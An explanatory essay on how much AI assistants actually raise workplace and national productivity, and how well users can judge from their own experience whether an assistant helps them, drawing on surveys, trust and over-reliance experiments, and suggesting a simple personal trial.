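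The word "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, comes from the best-known attempt to measure this loss. In August and September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of them had received workslop in the past month and needed an average of two hours to deal with each incident. It estimates the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

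The monthly cost of $186 per employee matches the annual total of about $9 million only if it applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $75 a month. If every employee cost the company $186 a month, the annual total would be $22 million.

A bigger problem is that colleagues also spend time on bad documents written without AI. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, one of the researchers says the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $9 million counts the full two hours, AI is responsible for about a sixth of it, or $1.5 million. That estimate still depends on recipients' guesses about which documents came from an AI and how long they would have spent dealing with a human version.

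*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) cites the survey as an example of eye-catching numbers produced by weak methods. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result, because it presents its platform as a solution. The survey does make it likely that many office workers receive AI-written documents that annoy them, but it's a poor basis for estimating what those documents cost.

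### What companies and national statistics show

In the Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US businesses used AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 41%, as Willison (2026) calculates from recent surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Census figures from before November 2025 are much lower, partly because the question then covered only AI used to produce goods or services. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a higher figure from payment data, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September, though a subscription doesn't show how much anyone used it.

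Last winter, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their headcount in the previous six months. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) takes this as good news for workers. But only about 18% of firms used AI at the time, so the 4.3% that reported a change could be almost a quarter of the firms using AI. About as many of them had added jobs as had cut them.

Managers see much less benefit from AI for their companies than for themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of those who used AI in their jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share hadn't grown in a year, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale. Few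 companies can isolate AI's effect on profit, so these answers are largely opinions, and McKinsey sells advice on closing the gap between personal and company gains. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years.

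In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, called the signs of higher US productivity from AI "debatable and not large". *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending money on AI and feeling richer because of it, so they don't measure whether AI helps people get more done.

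### Small, hidden or delayed gains

The national figures may be weak because the gains are real but small. US workers spent 6.3% of their hours using generative AI in May 2026. If AI cut the time for that work by 30%, as in many trials, the work would otherwise have taken 9% of present hours, so the saving is about 2.7% of all hours. According to 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?", 2026), Furman guessed in July that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. That is less than a fifth of 2.7%. People may have lost the rest to review, slower steps and unwanted text, or they may save less time in their jobs than in trials. If this explanation is right, productivity will rise gradually as people use AI for more of their work.

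Another explanation is that official statistics miss much of the benefit. RAND, a US research institute, points out that GDP largely leaves out what people gain from free services such as chatbots, and that statisticians struggle to measure improvements in quality. GDP doesn't count the benefit to someone who finally understands a diagnosis thanks to a free chatbot, or to a civil servant who uses the saved time for a lunchtime walk. If such gains were large, people would demand a lot of money to give up their assistants, even while measured productivity barely moved. This explanation is more convincing for private use than for work. It can't easily explain what executives say about their own firms, because they don't need GDP statistics to notice higher profits.

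The gains may also not appear until companies reorganise. Economists call this a J-curve, because productivity can dip while employees learn and experiment, then rise once the new way of working produces results. Electric motors are the usual example. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that factories had been laid out around one large engine that drove machines through belts, so owners had to redesign the buildings to get the full benefit of electricity. The developers that He and colleagues studied also improved with practice. Their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months.

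If delay is the main explanation, companies that adopted AI early should pull ahead of similar companies that started later, and more of them should report higher profits each year. Neither had happened in the Danish data by the end of 2024 or in McKinsey's latest survey. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson nevertheless argued in early 2026 that the "harvest phase" had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve are more cautious. They expect large effects eventually, but find that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

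The evidence so far therefore fits small gains best, though delay is a plausible reason to expect larger ones later. Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The bet is a poor test of AI, though. Furman calculates that growth has averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. If that also holds for the measure in the bet, Brynjolfsson needs an average of only about 1.3% for the rest of the decade. Growth was higher than that even in the 2010s, a slow decade before AI chat assistants were available, when it averaged 1.5% a year according to Syverson (2026) in *Understanding AI and Productivity*.

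## How well can users tell whether an assistant is helping them?

People can't learn from national statistics whether an assistant helps with their own work. Most people decide after a few attempts that the tool is "useless" or "transformative". Either judgment can easily be wrong, because a few attempts are weak evidence and people often never learn which answers were false.

### What a few tries can show

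Suppose an assistant gets a certain kind of request right 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent. About 67% of people who try it five times will see at least one failure (1 − 0.8^5), and the other third will see none. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, about 23% will still see a failure in five tries.

If a user initially thinks an assistant is equally likely to be right 80% or 95% of the time, seeing exactly one failure in five tries should raise the probability that it is the worse kind only from 50% to 67%. Five successes in five tries don't prove much either, since an assistant that is right just 55% of the time has a 5% chance of achieving that. It takes about 50 tries to tell the 80% assistant from the 95% one with any confidence, because the worse one would then fail about ten times and the better one two or three times.

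Harsh judgements of an assistant also tend to rest on fewer attempts than favourable ones. Users who quit after the first failure never see the successes that might have followed, while those who are lucky at first keep going and eventually see some failures.

### Losing trust after a mistake

People may also react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In most of them, participants acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students would rank among their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, each participant saw how accurate the model's predictions were, how accurate human predictions were, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's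 predictions or a human's, usually their own.

Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, although it beat the humans in every experiment. The humans' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about the students, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task about airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the humans' larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on a human.

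Judging by the bonuses in the first experiment, however, the model came within five percentiles of a student's true rank only about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for the participants. People who see a tool miss that often may reasonably doubt it, even if they are wrong to prefer their own estimates. An assistant that fails once in 20 requests gives them much less reason to stop using it.

A later paper, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), reports that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This is compatible with the earlier finding of aversion to algorithms, because that aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the earlier research who had not seen the model's results were more confident in it than in the human.

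Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. With an aversion of that size, a random person's rating of an AI would be lower than another person's rating of the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that the aversion is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

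According to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which covers 163 studies, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer the human. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example of where people prefer AI, and film recommendations as an example of where they prefer a human. A traveller might therefore accept an assistant's budget but resist its choice of restaurant, even if both are equally good.

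Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output even slightly. Chat users can edit any draft they receive, so one bad sentence may put them off less than one bad forecast did in the earlier experiments.

Trust in chat assistants seems to start high and fall when people see errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had either GPT-5 or another participant advise people on tricky questions about science, logic and probability. The adviser argued for the right answer to either all of the first four questions or only two, and people learned the right answer after each question. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the person's original answer.

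| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched to GPT-5's answer | Switched to the human adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 90% | 51% |
| Two right, two wrong | 55% | 45% |

The mixed record reduced GPT-5's influence by 35 percentage points and the human's by only 6, which resembles algorithm aversion. But even with two errors in four, GPT-5 was at least as persuasive as a person with a perfect record. People may therefore still trust an assistant too much after seeing it fail, even if they trust it much less than before.

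### Accepting wrong answers that sound right

People can lose trust in an assistant only if they find out it was wrong. In two earlier experiments with GPT-4.5, Jones and colleagues asked about a fifth question, on which students were unsure of their answers. The assistant again disagreed with the students and was right about half the time.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Persuaded, with feedback after each question | Persuaded, without feedback |
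|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students received no feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the assistant made no difference. In a third experiment, the fifth question was one that students had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. An assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 48% of the students without feedback to abandon the right answer, compared with 21% of those with feedback.

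These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up. But the instructions were the same with and without feedback, so they can't explain the difference. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. A traveller soon discovers that a museum is closed, but someone who follows poor career advice may not know for years, and may then attribute the result to the economy.

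In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people rely too much on an assistant. They gave 359 people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two-thirds of the participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it up to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

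| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant available | 45.8% |
| Assistant set to be right | 71.0% |
| Assistant set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

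The assistant nevertheless helped slightly on average, despite being wrong about half the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, people would solve about 51% of the puzzles, 5 percentage points more than without it. If the other figures stayed the same, the assistant would raise accuracy whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time:

(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5) = 36%

Confidence rose by about 12 points, more than twice as much as accuracy would. So a person can be right that an assistant helps them but badly overestimate how much.

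In another of their experiments, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% without pay or feedback. Because participants got both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more, but the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback caused much of the increase.

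An assistant can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without AI said "I don't know" to 17% of the questions, got 28% right and reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100. With AI available, they said "I don't know" to 1%, got 10% right and reported an average confidence of 76.

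When the researchers paid for right answers and deducted money for wrong ones, people asked the AI slightly less often and got 17% right. People with the same incentives but no AI still did far better, at 33%. This shows that people can feel much better informed while the assistant is making them less accurate. It doesn't show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers chose the questions to make it fail.

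The same people can trust an AI too much on some questions and too little on others. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right in 75% of cases. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all cases and accepted wrong advice in about 15.3%. Following the advice every time would have made them right 75% of the time, but they were right at most 64% of the time. Making the advice more detailed changed how often they followed it, but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. Telling users to be more sceptical may therefore just replace one kind of error with the other.

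How people use an assistant's replies can reveal whether they rely on them too much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) studied 77 people who answered quiz questions, summarised articles and planned trips with an assistant that gave them planted falsehoods. Those who relied on it too heavily often didn't read the task properly and copied whole paragraphs. Doubt helped only when people stopped to check, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

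### Why success on one task says little about another

Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. People expect similar patterns from language models, whose abilities are often distributed differently.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would do on another. They collected nearly 19,000 judgements, with questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. Wrong answers tended to influence them more than right ones. A program trained on the responses estimated a 46% chance that someone would change their view after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

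Some of these inferences were wrong. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed at another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A more capable assistant can therefore produce worse results if people misjudge where to use it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. If a user gives the first model only arithmetic questions and gives the second equal numbers of all three kinds, the first gets everything right and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

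To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well their abilities matched people's expectations. Trusting a model when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong both earned credit. GPT-4 scored highest when these counted equally, but lowest when errors counted so heavily that a sensible user would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure it was right. The gap in that case was small, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392. The test also used predicted expectations instead of watching people choose tasks. It shows that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model easier to judge, but gives little reason to think that stronger models are more dangerous.

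All eight models are now old, but newer systems are still uneven across tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, did much better on some kinds of research task than on others. So a person who finds that an assistant got two of three facts about their home town wrong has learned very little about whether it can shorten a letter.

### How much faster people think they are

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, how much AI tools had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question.

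Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI. Without AI, the website would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, and the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic seems 3.9 times as fast. But they would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website is only slightly more useful than what they would have done in those 4 hours, the real gain is tiny.

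METR doubts even the lower figures for value. Its own staff, who know from an earlier trial that programmers can feel faster while working more slowly, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold in two or more answers. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Answers also differed noticeably between questions about value that should have produced similar results.

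The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the answers describe agents as well as chat assistants. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests they sincerely value them. METR considers this weak evidence too, partly because the sacrifice was hypothetical and employers receive much of the benefit.

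Records of actual work can also exaggerate the gain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. The researcher who did the analysis thinks their overall productivity rose by much less, because the estimate covers only tasks that people chose to do with the agent. Users may likewise overestimate how much an assistant helps if they remember the tasks it sped up and forget the work it didn't.

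### When the user is right to see no benefit

Some people use a good assistant sensibly and still gain nothing. Suppose a social worker needs 15 minutes to write up a home visit, and everything that matters is in their memory. Explaining it to an assistant takes 8 minutes, and checking that the draft hasn't changed the meaning takes another 9, so they lose 2 minutes even if the assistant makes no mistakes.

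If typing in the background information takes nearly as long as the job itself, the social worker can find that out in two or three tries. A small sample can be a good guide to extra work that comes up every time, but it is a poor guide to how often an assistant makes errors.

Like the programmers in METR's first trial, experienced workers may gain nothing from an assistant, especially if checking its answer means redoing the work. The economist Anders Humlum told Fortune that many real tasks aren't as easy as typing into ChatGPT, and pointed to how much experts know from experience.

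People go wrong when they apply such a verdict to everyone else, or even to the rest of their own work. The social worker might still save time by asking the assistant for a plain-language version of a public leaflet. A programmer whose tests catch most errors shouldn't conclude that the social worker is using the assistant badly.

### How an old verdict survives

People who give up on an assistant stop seeing how well it works. Someone who tried a free model in 2024 and found it full of errors won't learn from their own experience that assistants have become more accurate since.

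The film questions show how much the choice of model can matter. Step 3.5 Flash almost always got them wrong, but when Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. A person who judged all AI by the first model would have underestimated the others. An enthusiast with an expensive subscription may make the opposite mistake and recommend a free assistant that can't do the same work.

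"Try the latest model" is still a poor answer to give every complaint, since there will always be another model. It is good advice when the old model lacked knowledge or made reasoning errors that newer ones avoid, but it doesn't address the social worker's problem, which is the time it takes to explain the visit.

### A fair test on one's own work

A fair personal test resembles a small controlled trial:

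1. List about 20 real tasks from the coming weeks before using the assistant on any of them, and estimate how long each would take by hand.
2. Toss a coin for each task to decide whether to use the assistant.
3. Record the total working time, including writing requests, waiting, checking, retrying and repairing. If the assistant fails and the job has to be done by hand, count both attempts.
4. Check all the results to the same standard, preferably with a colleague who doesn't know which ones involved the assistant.
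5. Note the model and its settings, and compare each recorded time with the original estimate.

Choosing the tasks in advance stops users from picking ones that confirm their opinion of the assistant, such as trick questions or easy wins. The estimates matter because tasks differ so much in length. If individual task times typically differ from the average by 50%, the averages of two groups of ten tasks would typically differ by about 22% through chance alone (50% × √(2 ÷ 10)). Estimates good enough to halve the unexplained variation would reduce this to 11%. Even then, the test could detect a halving of working time, but not a 5% saving.

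Twenty tasks are also too few to measure rare errors. If a careful check of ten results finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, because an assistant with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. Anyone who passes the assistant's work on to clients should therefore keep checking it after a successful test.

The test should include questions whose answers the user doesn't know. People like to quiz an assistant on their own subject because they can check the answers immediately, but the assistant may do much better or worse on the subjects where they need help. They can write down its answers to a few unfamiliar questions, then look up the right ones. This takes time, but it provides the feedback that everyday use often lacks.
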